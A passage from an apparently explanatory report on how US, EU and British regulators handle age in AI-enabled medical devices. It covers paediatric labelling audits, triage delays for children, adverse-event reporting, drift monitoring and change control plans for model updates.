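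Wolf and colleagues found a sensitivity of 85.7% and a specificity of 79.3% in an earlier study of young people. Detecting the disease in six of seven patients would give that sensitivity, and the confidence interval would then run from 42% to almost 100%. In both studies, specificity was about 12 percentage points lower than in adults, which suggests that the difference is real. Young retinas reflect more light, and the model may sometimes mistake these reflections for damage.

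That difference affects how many families receive a false alarm. If 6% of 1,000 young people had the disease, the device would correctly flag about 51 and wrongly flag about 195 at the accuracy measured in the earlier study. At its adult accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 87. Specialists could accept the extra referrals because far more patients would be examined, but the FDA would have to weigh them before agreeing to a lower age limit.

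#### Why the age limit stays at 22

To change a device's indications, its maker must apply to the FDA, even if a published trial supports the change. In its 2025 clearance letter for Canvas Dx, the FDA restated the general rule that a major change in intended use requires a new premarket notification. Digital Diagnostics would have to submit evidence for the younger patients, and the FDA would have to accept it. The agency publishes only the 510(k) submissions that it clears, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company has made one that is pending or was unsuccessful.

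ACCESS shows that an examination in the clinic reaches more young people. An indication depends first on whether the result is correct, so an application would also need evidence of accuracy. At a prevalence of 6%, researchers would have to examine about 2,300 young people to find the 139 with the disease needed to estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points.

Extrapolation could reduce that number, because the eye disease affects the same blood vessels at age 15 as at age 45, but the lower specificity is a reason not to rely on adult data alone. A follow-up study, ACCESS2, enrolled patients at the same centre from July 2022 to April 2025. *Neuroretinal Layer Thinning on OCT Imaging and Hemoglobin A1c in Youth*, a substudy of 286 participants with type 1 diabetes, included an enriched group of 15 participants who had the eye disease or were at high risk of it.

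A doctor can use LumineticsCore off-label on a 15-year-old. The published evidence contains more information about this use than Medo ARIA's summary contains about its authorised use on babies' hips.

### What the regulator accepted

| Device | Evidence from children behind the US authorisation | Patients in the youngest group | Results by age in the FDA record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medo ARIA, 0 to 12 months | Not stated | Not stated | No results of any kind |
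| Canvas Dx, 18 to 72 months | Prospective trial, 425 children | 56 under two years | None; the published paper splits them at age three |
| BoneView, 2 years and over | 2,000 stored X-ray examinations | Not stated | None; results by body area only |
| LumineticsCore, 22 years and over | None, because the indication is for adults | None | Not applicable |

The regulatory route and the type of device explain these differences better than the patients' ages do. Babies differ most from adults, but the device for babies has the least public evidence. ARIA's maker could claim equivalence to a measuring program, while Canvas Dx had no predicate, so its maker had to show that it worked. The FDA's special controls for autism aids now require later makers to test sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values against a reference diagnosis, but do not require results by age.

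The FDA accepted stored images for BoneView, which is reasonable for measuring a model's accuracy. A prospective trial was harder to avoid for Canvas Dx because the device needs new home videos and fresh answers from parents and doctors. The estimate of Canvas Dx's sensitivity is still less precise, because it is based on 64 autistic children who received a result, while BoneView's estimate in young patients is based on 1,000 examinations with a fracture.

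Neither FDA record includes the device's accuracy in two-year-olds, although both indications cover that age. Gleamer reported the patients' average age and age range, so it must have known their ages. It could have added a table of results by age group without collecting more X-rays.

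## What the labels and public records of authorised AI devices say about age

The indications for most AI-enabled devices on the US market do not mention age, and the devices' public summaries seldom give the ages of the patients in the validation study. Two research teams checked the FDA documents for almost every device on the agency's list, and one counted 42 devices for children while the other counted 149. Most of the difference comes from devices with general wording such as "all ages".

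### What the FDA's list contains

Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI-based devices in September 2026, up from 1,451 the year before. The list is incomplete. According to the technology company IntuitionLabs, the FDA finds devices by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms.

The FDA's list of authorised AI devices gives each device's name, company, submission number, decision date, review panel and product code, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The list has no field for age, so counting the devices for children means opening each device's documents, usually PDFs, and interpreting the wording.

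### Two counts of devices for children

Zapotoczny and colleagues looked for patient ages in the indications of the 952 entries on the list in November 2024. They used a language model to pick out the indications from the text of each file, and people then checked the output. Four entries had no indications to check. The researchers searched the other 948 for numbers and for words such as "adult" or "newborns", and counted patients up to 17 as children.

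| Patients in the indications | Devices | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Age not mentioned | 565 | 59.6% |
| Adults only | 237 | 25.0% |
| All ages, or adults and children in general terms | 102 | 10.8% |
| Specific ages under 18 | 42 | 4.4% |
| Fetuses | 2 | 0.2% |

Of the 42 devices for specific ages under 18, 35 also cover adults. The other seven are only for children, and they represent five distinct products because two are modified versions. Eighteen of the 42 are in radiology, 13 in neurology and 4 in cardiology. (The paper's text gives 14 for cardiology, but its table and percentage show 4.) Ten of the 18 clinical areas on the list, including ophthalmology and dentistry, have no such devices.

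Using the FDA's own age limit of 22 would raise this count from 42 to 116, because another 74 devices have indications that start between 18 and 21. Only 15 of the 116 use the age bands that the FDA recommends.

Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined 876 devices that the FDA had listed by March 2024. Two researchers read the approval documents independently, and a third settled disagreements. They classed a device as paediatric if the documents explicitly mentioned approval for patients under 18. By this definition, 149 devices (17.0%) were paediatric. Another 292 were explicitly for adults only, and the documents for the other 435 did not mention use in children.

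### Why the counts differ

The two counts probably differ because Brewster and colleagues counted general wording as an explicit mention of children, while Zapotoczny and colleagues put it in a separate category. Adding that category to Zapotoczny's 42 devices gives 144, close to Brewster's 149, and the totals also match well within each specialty. The age limit cannot explain the difference, because both teams used the same one.

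| Specialty | Zapotoczny: specific ages under 18 | Zapotoczny: general wording | Zapotoczny: sum | Brewster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Radiology | 18 | 93 | 111 | 119 |
| Cardiology | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Neurology | 13 | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Other | 7 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| All | 42 | 102 | 144 | 149 |

Zapotoczny and colleagues classified 72 more devices than Brewster's team but found five fewer with any mention of children. The teams disagreed more about devices with no mention of age, of which Zapotoczny's team found 130 more. The extra devices can account for at most 72 of these, so the teams probably classified more than 50 of the same devices differently, possibly because Brewster's team used the approval documents as a whole, while Zapotoczny's team used only the indications. A summary might describe testing in adults even if the indications do not mention age.

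The smaller count is therefore the better guide to how many makers have named specific ages under 18, and the larger count is the better guide to how many devices have any paediatric claim. Neither shows how many devices are suitable for infants, because both include devices indicated only from age 16.

### Whether makers reported testing on children

Brewster and colleagues also checked whether the validation data for the 149 paediatric devices included anyone under 18.

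| Patients in the validation data | Devices | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Included children | 28 | 18.8% |
| Adults only | 22 | 14.8% |
| Not clear from the documents | 99 | 66.4% |

The 28 devices are a minimum, because the makers of the 99 unclear devices may also have tested them on children. If all of them had, the share would be 85%. Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven't been tested in children* therefore goes too far when it says that makers used children's data to build the algorithms of only a fifth of these devices. The audit measured what makers disclosed about validation, not what data they used for training.

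The 22 devices whose documents describe tests only on adults are stronger evidence of a problem, because their indications cover children. The FDA may have accepted other evidence for some of them, such as bench tests or an argument for extrapolating from adults to children, but the audit does not report any.

Even the 28 devices may have had little testing in children, since a single child was enough to put a device in that row. In *Describing Inconsistencies in Pediatric Labeling of Medical Devices*, Zapotoczny, Snitman and colleagues (2025) found such cases among 101 high-risk devices, most of them without AI, that the FDA had reported to Congress as paediatric. Two had studies in which the only participant under 18 was one 17-year-old.

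The ages studied often did not match the ages on the label. Of the 33 devices with participants under 18 in their studies, only 13 had indications that gave specific paediatric ages. Seven other devices were indicated for patients under 18, although their study summaries covered only adults or gave no ages. In one case, the trial enrolled older adults weighing at least 36 kg, but one version of the device was for children aged 1 to 8 weighing no more than 25 kg. The FDA authorised these devices through premarket approval or the humanitarian exemption, for which it publishes more about the evidence than it does for a 510(k).

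### Review times and registered trials

The FDA took a median of 162 days to review the 42 devices with specific paediatric ages, compared with 134 days for the others, according to Zapotoczny and colleagues. The documents for six of the 42 (14.3%) listed a registered clinical trial, compared with 2.2% of the others. The researchers suggest that reviewers may expect more evidence specific to children, though their breakdown by type of label gives reasons to be cautious about that explanation.

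| Indications | Median review time | With a registered trial |
|---|---:|---:|
| Specific ages under 18 | 162 days | 14.3% |
| Adults (35 of these devices also cover children) | 158 days | 6.6% |
| Age not mentioned | 134 days | 1.4% |
| All ages, in general terms | 107 days | 0% |

Devices for adults took almost as long to review as those for children, so the longer reviews may have more to do with the kinds of device that have ages on their labels than with children. Devices for "all ages" have the broadest claim, but they had the quickest reviews and no registered trials. More than 90% of them are in radiology, where reviews are generally quick.

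The mix of specialties also affects the trial figures. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found registered trials for 9.7% of neurology devices but only 0.3% of radiology devices. Neurology accounts for 31% of the 42 paediatric devices but less than 4% of the whole list. If a paediatric label made no difference, about three of the 42 would have a registered trial, based on the rates for each specialty. Six did, but with so few devices the difference could be due to chance.

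Trial registration is also a poor measure of what reviewers ask for. Makers do not always list their trials in the summary, and a test on stored images, like the one behind BoneView's paediatric clearance, usually does not need to be registered. A company may also run a trial for other reasons, for example to persuade hospitals to buy the product. The FDA's questions to makers during review would be better evidence, but they are confidential.

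### Thin evidence for adults too

Published trials are rare for AI-enabled devices in general. Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for trials of all 1,357 devices on the market by 5 December 2025.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication linked to the trial | 12 | 0.9% |
| Trial measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life | 3 | 0.2% |

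They took most of the trial numbers from the FDA's summaries, so they will have missed trials that makers left out of them. They also point out that a lack of published evidence does not prove that the FDA's review was inadequate. But the figures show that hospitals can rarely find public proof that such software improves the health of patients of any age.

Almost all of the 34 trials excluded children, and only four reported results by age group. Most measured accuracy or another indirect outcome, and companies sponsored 32 of the trials.

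Public evidence of accuracy is more common but far from universal. Hayes (2025), in *Study: Data lacking for AI-enabled medical devices cleared by FDA*, reported that clinical performance studies were available for 505 of 903 devices (55.9%) when the FDA cleared them. Brewster and colleagues found patients' ages in the validation data for 242 of 876 devices (27.6%). *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found demographic characteristics for only 31 of 691 devices (4.5%). That figure seems to concern race and ethnicity, because the paper groups the 31 devices by their share of minority participants.

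Doctors therefore rarely know whether a device helps patients of any age, and they often do not know whether it is accurate in children.

### European products

No comparable audit of age exists for Europe, partly because makers rarely publish their intended use statements. For *How AI should be used in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues (2024) had to ask companies for the statements for 203 CE-marked radiology products. They received 157 and analysed 139 after removing duplicates and discontinued products.

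Only 29 of the 139 statements (21%) identified the intended patients. Among triage products, 2 of 18 did. The researchers counted any description of patients by age, health or condition, so these figures overstate how many statements gave an age. One statement counted because it referred to the "female population" having screening mammograms.

The short statements for ten of the 32 products certified under the current device Regulation identified the product's patients (31%), compared with 19 of the 107 certified under the older directives (18%). The Regulation may have improved the statements, but the numbers are small and the two groups contain different kinds of product. A maker may also describe its patients in the technical documentation, as the Regulation requires, but leave them out of the short statement. That would satisfy a notified body but would not help a radiologist who sees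 only the statement.

Two reviews from 2021 looked for paediatric products on the European market. *Current and emerging artificial intelligence applications for pediatric musculoskeletal radiology* found an explicit mention of use in children for 3 of 17 bone and joint products. *Current and emerging artificial intelligence applications in chest imaging* found more than 40 chest products, none developed and certified specifically for children. The market has since changed, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

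### Why a US label can omit age

The general rules for device labels, in Part 801 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, require the name and address of the business responsible for the device, its intended use and directions for using it. They do not require an age range or a statement about whether the FDA has authorised the device for children. However, the special controls for some device types require a description of the intended patients.

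Drug labels differ from device labels because Congress legislated for drugs separately. Zapotoczny and colleagues' 2025 study traces the paediatric requirements for drugs to laws passed in 2002 and 2003. In 2019 the FDA also issued guidance on the wording of drug labels, recommending phrases such as "pediatric patients X to Y years old", but it has no such standard for devices.

Without a standard, even the FDA has interpreted missing ages inconsistently. In the same study, the indications for 42 of the 101 high-risk devices did not mention age. In its reports to Congress, the agency described 22 of these devices as suitable for patients aged 18 or older and 14 as having no stated age.

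### How to read an indication that omits age

A missing age limit is neither permission from the FDA to use a device on children nor a warning against it. The safest reading is that the maker and the FDA have left the question open in public. Nelson, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *The Need for Informed Use of AI-Enabled Devices in Pediatric Patients*, a guide by FDA scientists and radiologists, describe how a doctor can look for an answer:

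1. Find the device in the FDA's 510(k) database and read its indications for use.
2. Check the 510(k) summary for the ages and sizes of the patients in the tests.
3. Ask the manufacturer for the user manual, which may contain more detail.
4. If the answer is still missing, ask the manufacturer directly for the youngest age and smallest size tested.

In the guide's example, the indications for a chest X-ray product cover "adult and pediatric patients" without giving ages. At the fourth step, the doctor learns that the youngest patient in the tests was 12. The indications would still allow the product to be used on a two-year-old, although it wasn't tested on children that young. The guide adds that a patient's size often matters more than age for X-ray devices, so the doctor should ask about both.

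Brewster and colleagues found 22 devices with paediatric indications whose documents described validation only in adults. Nelson and colleagues are therefore too confident when they write that an indication covering adults and children means that the device "has been tested and proven to work" in both groups. This should be true, because performance data must support the indications, but doctors should ask for the test results even when the indications mention children.

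| Indications | Use on a five-year-old | What the doctor still needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| "22 years and older" | Off-label | Whether anyone has tested the device on children |
| "2 years and older" | Within the indications | How accurate it was around age five |
| "All ages" or "adult and pediatric patients" | Within the indications | The youngest age tested and the number of children in each age band |
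| Age not mentioned | Unclear | Whether the FDA considered children, and whether the maker tested any |

Only 36% of the paediatric devices in Brewster and colleagues' audit had public summaries that described patients' ages, so many doctors will have to ask the company for this information. If the company has no data from children, a hospital can run the software on its own stored images or test it silently, with no one acting on the results. *AI Implementation in Pediatric Radiology for Patient Safety*, a joint statement by several radiology societies, recommends such a pilot and warns that tools developed for adults "are not automatically valid for pediatric use".

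### The radiologists' warning about triage tools

Triage software can harm children even in hospitals that follow its label and use it only on adults. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the US radiologists' professional body, began warning about this in 2022. Sammer (2022) wrote *AI Was Not Designed for Pediatric Patients* as chair of the college's working group on AI for children. Of the 193 FDA-cleared tools in the college's catalogue in July 2022, six (3%) were for children. All six processed images or took measurements, and none was for triage, detection or diagnosis. In 2023, the FDA cleared a detection tool, BoneView, for children.

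Sammer described at least two cases in which staff misunderstood a missing flag. The hospitals treated both adults and children but ran the software only on adults. Staff saw no flag on a child's scan and assumed that the software had found nothing abnormal, when it had never analysed the scan. A message such as SmartChest's "NOT PROCESSED" would reduce this risk, provided that staff understood it.

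The second danger is delay. Suppose a child's head scan is fifth in the queue and each scan takes ten minutes to read. The software flags three adults' scans behind it and moves them to the front. The child's scan is now eighth, so a radiologist reads it half an hour later than without the software. If the child has bleeding in the skull, the delay could be dangerous, even though the software did not analyse the child's scan and worked correctly on the adults' scans.

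Running the software on children as well would put their scans in the same system, but it might miss a child's bleed or flag normal anatomy. *Supporting Your Practice with AI Resources for Pediatric Radiology* (Sammer, 2022) describes this dilemma and reports that only just over a quarter of children's CT scans took place at children's hospitals. Most children's CT scans therefore take place where software for adults may also be in use.

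The American College of Radiology advises hospitals to tell radiologists and technologists when software does not run on children, and to check whether children's scans take longer to reach a radiologist when triage software covers only adults. A hospital can check this using the times already in its records, without any paediatric data from the manufacturer.

In a study cited by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Sammer and colleagues ran an adult-trained tool for detecting bleeding in the skull on CT scans of children aged 6 to 17. Sammer told the outlet that hospitals would still need to find out whether such a tool speeds up their work, and what happens to patients whose scans it does not triage. Those patients would include all infants and toddlers if a hospital used the tool only from age six.

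## Surveillance and software updates after release

Makers often release AI-enabled devices with little evidence about children, so a fault that affects only children may first appear in clinical use. US, EU and British rules all require makers to report serious harm, but none routinely requires them to report a device's accuracy by age. Makers also update their models after release. US regulators can authorise some updates in advance, but makers generally cannot use that route to add children to a device's indications.

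### A missed diagnosis in the US reporting system

Suppose a hospital uses chest X-ray triage software indicated for "all ages". The software fails to flag a pneumothorax in an eight-month-old, and no radiologist reads the X-ray for four hours. By then the baby has stopped breathing and has a lasting brain injury.

A radiologist or parent who suspects that AI software contributed to a child's serious injury or death can report it to the FDA, but federal rules do not require them to. A hospital that has information reasonably suggesting the software may have contributed must tell the maker within 10 working days, and must also tell the FDA if the patient died. The maker then has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA, or five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices mentions these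 duties only in a footnote and does not explain how they apply to a model's errors.

The standard report form asks for the patient's age or date of birth, sex and weight, so the FDA could look for a pattern among infants. But reporters only have to supply what they know or can reasonably find out. For the device, the form asks for the brand name, the model, serial and lot numbers, and the unique device identifier, a code that makers must assign to most devices. It has no separate field for the software version or the operating point. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), a law firm's summary, notes that a maker needs a new identifier when it creates a new version or model. The new identifier helps investigators only if the hospital recorded which version was running when the event occurred.

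#### From a report to a recall

The maker has to investigate. It might rerun the baby's X-ray through the same version, search its complaint files for other missed cases in infants, and test the model on more infant images. If it finds a fault, it can retrain the model, change the operating point, add a minimum age or warn hospitals. If it starts a correction or removal to reduce a risk to health, it must generally tell the FDA within 10 working days of starting.

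The FDA treats many such corrections as recalls, even if every hospital keeps the software. It assigns each recall to one of three classes. Class I covers products with a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. Most recalls are voluntary, but the agency can order one if it finds that level of risk.

#### What recall counts can show

IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* cites a review of 691 FDA-cleared AI devices, of which about 40 (5.8%) were eventually recalled, mostly because of software problems. Zapotoczny and colleagues report a much higher rate, 136 of 952 entries (14.3%). The two figures come from different sets of devices and may also reflect different ways of matching recalls to devices.

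The second study also breaks recalls down by the ages in the indications. It lists recalls for 5 of the 42 devices labelled for specific ages under 18, 32 of the 102 labelled for all ages in general terms, 11 of the 272 labelled for adults, and 32 of the 565 that do not mention age. These figures add up to 80, which leaves at least 56 of the 136 recalls unexplained. Until someone resolves that gap, the breakdown cannot show whether devices labelled for children are more or less safe than others.

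Even a correct count of faults would include only those that somebody noticed. A device could have no recorded faults in children because they rarely use it or because nobody checks for its errors.

### Why an AI error may never count as a device failure

In the example, the hospital's records would show a busy night, a late reading and a sick baby. Staff might conclude that the radiology department was understaffed, because the X-ray would have waited just as long without the software. To determine the software's part in the delay, someone would have to check whether it had processed the image, what score it gave, and whether a flag would have moved the baby up the queue.

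Even if staff notice the missing flag, they may not regard it as a fault. A device with a sensitivity of 90% misses one sick patient in ten even when it works as labelled. US rules define a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and a single miss cannot show that. The duty to report a serious injury is broader and applies whenever a device may have contributed, whether or not it malfunctioned. The hospital should therefore report the baby's injury, but staff may not realise this if they think reporting is only for broken equipment.

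A single hospital may also be unable to detect a pattern of errors. Suppose 20 hospitals each see three infants a year with a pneumothorax. At a sensitivity of 90%, the software would miss six of the 60 cases, an average of 0.3 per hospital. At 70%, it would miss 18, an average of 0.9 per hospital, but almost four in five hospitals would still have at most one miss that year. Someone would have to combine the hospitals' results to detect the lower sensitivity.

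Many errors cause no reportable injury. A false alarm over a normal thymus might lead to an unnecessary CT scan, and a missed fracture might heal with a few extra weeks of pain. FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency has since replaced, listed questions for makers to consider when they applied for advance authorisation of software updates. These included how they would track misdiagnoses that "do not meet the criteria for an adverse event" and how they would identify changes in performance in subpopulations. The questions did not create a duty for all devices.

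### Section 522 orders

The FDA does not have to wait for reports. Under Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, it can order a maker to collect data on a device already in use. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, covers class II and class III devices that meet any one of four conditions:

- a failure would be reasonably likely to have serious consequences for health;
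- the FDA expects significant use in children;
- the device is an implant intended to stay in the body for more than a year;
- the device sustains or supports life and is intended for use outside hospitals and similar facilities.

A device can meet the condition about children even if its indications do not include them. The wording would let the FDA order surveillance of chest X-ray software labelled for adults if the agency expected many hospitals to use it on teenagers. For a device that meets this condition, the FDA can also make clearance or approval depend on surveillance. These powers let the agency obtain data from children that it cannot obtain when it reviews an adult-only device before sale. But their use is discretionary, and the statute does not define "significant use".

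| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The maker submits a surveillance plan | 30 days after receiving the order |
| The FDA decides whether the plan will produce useful data and whether the person in charge is qualified | 60 days after receiving the plan |
| Surveillance begins | 15 months after the order |
| Surveillance ends | Up to 36 months, unless the maker agrees to longer or the FDA prevails in a dispute procedure |

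The FDA can order a longer surveillance period for a device with significant use in children if it needs the time to study the device's effect on growth and development, or the effect of growth and other factors on the device. Congress probably had implants in mind, but the wording could also apply to software whose accuracy changes as a child's anatomy matures.

Thirty-six months may be enough to collect a useful sample if several hospitals take part. A single hospital that sees ten newborns a year with a disease would supply only 30 cases in that time, while five such hospitals would supply 150, slightly more than the 139 in the earlier sample-size calculation.

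#### Whether any AI device has received an order

In June 2026 the FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Database* listed 21 active orders. Judging by the product names, none concerns software that analyses medical images. Several concern equipment for children, including a spinal growth guidance system, a dialysis machine for very small patients and the SNOO, a motorised crib.

Among the devices on the list of active Section 522 orders, four systems that adjust insulin doses come closest to being AI-enabled: Control-IQ, SmartAdjust, DEKA Loop and iLet. According to the FDA, iLet decides on insulin doses autonomously for people aged 6 or older with type 1 diabetes. But an algorithm can adjust doses without using a model learned from data, and the list does not show whether these four use one. It is therefore unclear from these orders whether the FDA has ever used Section 522 for an AI-enabled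 device. The database also holds inactive orders, according to the FDA's *522 Postmarket Surveillance Studies Program*, so the active list alone cannot rule out an earlier case.

The FDA's March 2024 order for the iLet Bionic Pancreas is an example of software surveillance. *Observing the iLet Bionic Pancreas in real-world use for type 1 diabetes*, a summary of the trial's registry entry, describes a plan to follow about 1,875 people aged 6 and over for a year. A study of that size could report children's results separately if enough children enrolled. In June 2026, the FDA listed the study as "delayed", along with studies under 11 of the other 20 active orders.

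### Surveillance in the EU and Great Britain

The EU's medical device Regulation requires makers to have a surveillance plan and to collect data throughout a device's life. They must also plan to gather new clinical evidence on the device in use, known as clinical follow-up, or justify not doing so. One aim of follow-up is to identify systematic misuse or off-label use. The maker of X-ray software intended for adults should therefore look for signs that hospitals regularly use it on children. If they do, the maker might warn hospitals, add an age check or seek evidence for a wider intended purpose.

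Makers of devices in class IIa and above must also write periodic safety update reports. These summarise the surveillance data, the clinical follow-up findings and the balance of benefits and risks. They must also estimate the size and "other characteristics" of the population using the device. A maker could include age, but the Regulation does not name it.

Great Britain introduced similar rules on 16 June 2025. They apply to both UK-marked and EU-certified products sold there.

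| Duty | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance plan | Every device | Every device |
| Periodic report, class IIb and III | Every year | Every year |
| Periodic report, class IIa | At least every two years | At least every two years |
| Shorter surveillance report, class I | Updated when necessary | At least every three years |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 15 days |
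| Report of a death or unexpected serious deterioration | Within 10 days | Within 10 days |
| Report of a serious threat to public health | Within 2 days | Within 2 days |
| Accuracy by age | Not specifically required | Not specifically required |

The EU's incident form has fields for the software version and the patient's age, so investigators can link an error to a particular update more easily than with the US form. Serious incidents include those that might have led to serious harm but did not. The software's failure to flag the baby's X-ray could therefore be reportable even if a radiologist happened to open it early. But European hospitals have the same difficulty recognising that the software made a mistake.

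Both systems also require makers to report a significant rise in less serious incidents. A maker that calculates one trend for all patients could miss a rise among infants. The surveillance plan is the natural place to specify separate age bands, and in the EU, a notified body reviewing the plan for an all-ages product could ask for them.

### Drift and the shortage of sick children

A model can lose accuracy without anyone changing it. This is called drift, and it happens when the patients, equipment or medical practice no longer match the conditions in which the maker tested the model. For example, a hospital might buy new X-ray machines, or open a neonatal unit and start sending the software images of premature babies. Accuracy could then fall in children even if it stayed the same in adults.

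To detect a fall in sensitivity, a hospital needs patients with a confirmed disease. A standard approximation gives the number of cases:

n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the original sensitivity and p₁ is the lower one. The constants are set for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The formula gives n = 69 for a fall from 90% to 80% and n = 20 for a fall from 90% to 70%.

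Suppose a group of hospitals confirms 20 cases of pneumothorax a week in adults, one a week in adolescents and one a month in children under two.

| Patients | Time to detect a fall to 80% | Time to detect a fall to 70% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adults | 3.5 weeks | 1 week |
| Adolescents | 16 months | 20 weeks |
| Under two | 5 years 9 months | 20 months |

The hospitals would detect the same fall in sensitivity within a month in adults, but it could go undetected in infants for almost six years. Pooling all ages would not help, because children under two make up only about 1% of the cases. If sensitivity fell to 80% only in these children, the overall figure would drop by about a tenth of a percentage point.

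Makers could shorten the wait by pooling infant cases from many customers. Twenty hospital groups of this size would supply 69 cases in about three and a half months. The groups would have to share each patient's age, the software's output and the confirmed diagnosis. A fault limited to one hospital could go unnoticed in the pooled data.

A rise in false alarms is much easier to detect than a rise in missed cases, because most children who have an X-ray do not have the disease. If the hospitals took 200 X-rays a month of children under two, they could detect an increase in false alarms from 5% to 10% in less than a month, since they would need only about 150 images from healthy children. They could also track how often the software flags children in each age band, without waiting for a diagnosis. But a change in that rate might only mean that more sick babies were arriving, and the rate would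 barely change if the software missed more cases. With one pneumothorax per 200 X-rays, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 80% would lower the flag rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance has a section on performance monitoring. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comments, due by 1 December, on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in actual use, including how to detect and respond to drift. It discussed the subject again in its August 2026 paper on generative AI. None of these documents requires manufacturers to monitor for drift or to publish results by age.

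### Updating a model under a change plan

A maker that detects drift may want to retrain its model. In the United States, an update that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission to the FDA. Since the end of 2022, the Act has also let the FDA authorise planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The maker submits the plan with its application for the device and can later make the listed changes without a new submission.

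FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final but non-binding and applies to the 510(k), De Novo and PMA routes. It replaced the December 2024 version. According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, the revision removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy.

#### The three parts of a plan

In a hypothetical case, a company's chest X-ray software is indicated for all ages but detects only 80% of pneumothoraces in children under two. The company expects to obtain more infant X-rays after release and wants permission to retrain the model.

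**Planned modifications.** The first part lists a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Here the company might promise to raise sensitivity in children under two to at least 88% while keeping specificity above 90%. "Improve performance in children" would be too vague. The company must also state how often it expects to update the software, whether the updates are automatic, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

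The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps test images away from the developers. If the new model fails and the company cannot resolve the failure, the company must record the result and not release that update. The protocol also covers new labelling, monitoring, and conditions for returning to the old version.

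The company must follow these methods exactly. In one of the FDA's 2024 examples, a maker retrains ventilator software for patients with a particular disorder but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission even though the plan listed the change. The chest X-ray company could face the same problem if it promised that specialists in children's imaging would label the test images and then could not find enough of them. Brown and Szewczyk warn that departing from an authorised plan can make a device unlawful to sell.

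The third part, the **impact assessment**, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, separately and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. If the company retrained the software on data from infants, it would have to test whether accuracy fell in adults, as it did for some of the organ-outlining models described earlier, and whether the software became more likely to flag a normal thymus.

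Retraining a model to improve its accuracy in adults can make it less accurate in children. Suppose a test set contains 950 adults and 50 children, all with the disease. An update raises the number of adults detected from 855 to 893 but lowers the number of children detected from 42 to 35. Overall sensitivity rises from 89.7% to 92.8%, but sensitivity in children falls from 84% to 70%. A plan that set a pass mark only for the overall result would allow this update. Under the 2024 version of the guidance, makers were expected to consider age when choosing their data and to state whether the data would adequately represent subpopulations, but there was no minimum number of children.

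#### Whether a plan can add children

Under current FDA policy, a plan can improve a device's performance in children already covered by its indications, but it generally cannot extend an adult device to children. Changes must stay within the device's intended use and generally within its indications. In *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on the 2024 version, an agency official gave an example of an acceptable change, which was authorising a device for a subpopulation "within the originally indicated population" after retraining on more data from that group.

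FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a draft that covers all kinds of device, is more explicit. It lists changes that are generally not appropriate for a plan, including adding a new patient population, making a change that may need new clinical data, removing a contraindication, and fixing a safety problem or responding to a recall. If the baby's injury led to a recall, the maker would therefore probably need to submit the corrected model for review, even if it already had a plan for retraining.

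The International Medical Device Regulators Forum takes a similar view in *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026). It limits plans to the original intended use, but says they may cover retraining to "expand the subset of an existing patient population". That wording is slightly more permissive than the FDA's, because a regulator could describe the intended use of X-ray software without mentioning age. The document is not binding, and not every country accepts such plans.

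| Current indications | Change the maker wants | Could a plan cover it under FDA policy? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 years and older | Add patients aged 12 to 21 | Generally no |
| All ages | Raise sensitivity in children under two | Yes, if the plan specifies the change and the test |
| All ages | Add a claim of better accuracy in infants to the label | Possibly, but only if the plan included it |
| Age not mentioned | State that the device is suitable for infants | Unclear |

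The third row resembles another of the FDA's 2024 examples, in which a maker of shoulder ultrasound software for adults and children retrains its model and wants the label to mention better performance in some of the children. The maker needs a new submission because its plan covered only a general improvement in accuracy.

The last row matters because many indications omit age. The 2024 draft generally allows a plan to describe a subset of the patients already covered, but not to change an indication from "general to specific". A maker could argue that the indication always covered infants, and the FDA could answer that naming them for the first time creates a new claim. The agency would then have to decide which patients the original indication covered, which it and the maker may not have settled when the device was cleared.

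The FDA keeps most new indications out of predetermined change control plans because it is hard to judge in advance whether a device will remain safe and effective with them. That reason is strong for children if the maker has no paediatric data when it applies, but weaker if the maker already has results in 16-year-olds and wants to add 14-year-olds after a test whose details the FDA has approved. The agency allows some exceptions, such as adding compatible equipment, and encourages makers to discuss others before they apply.

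#### What updates do to surveillance

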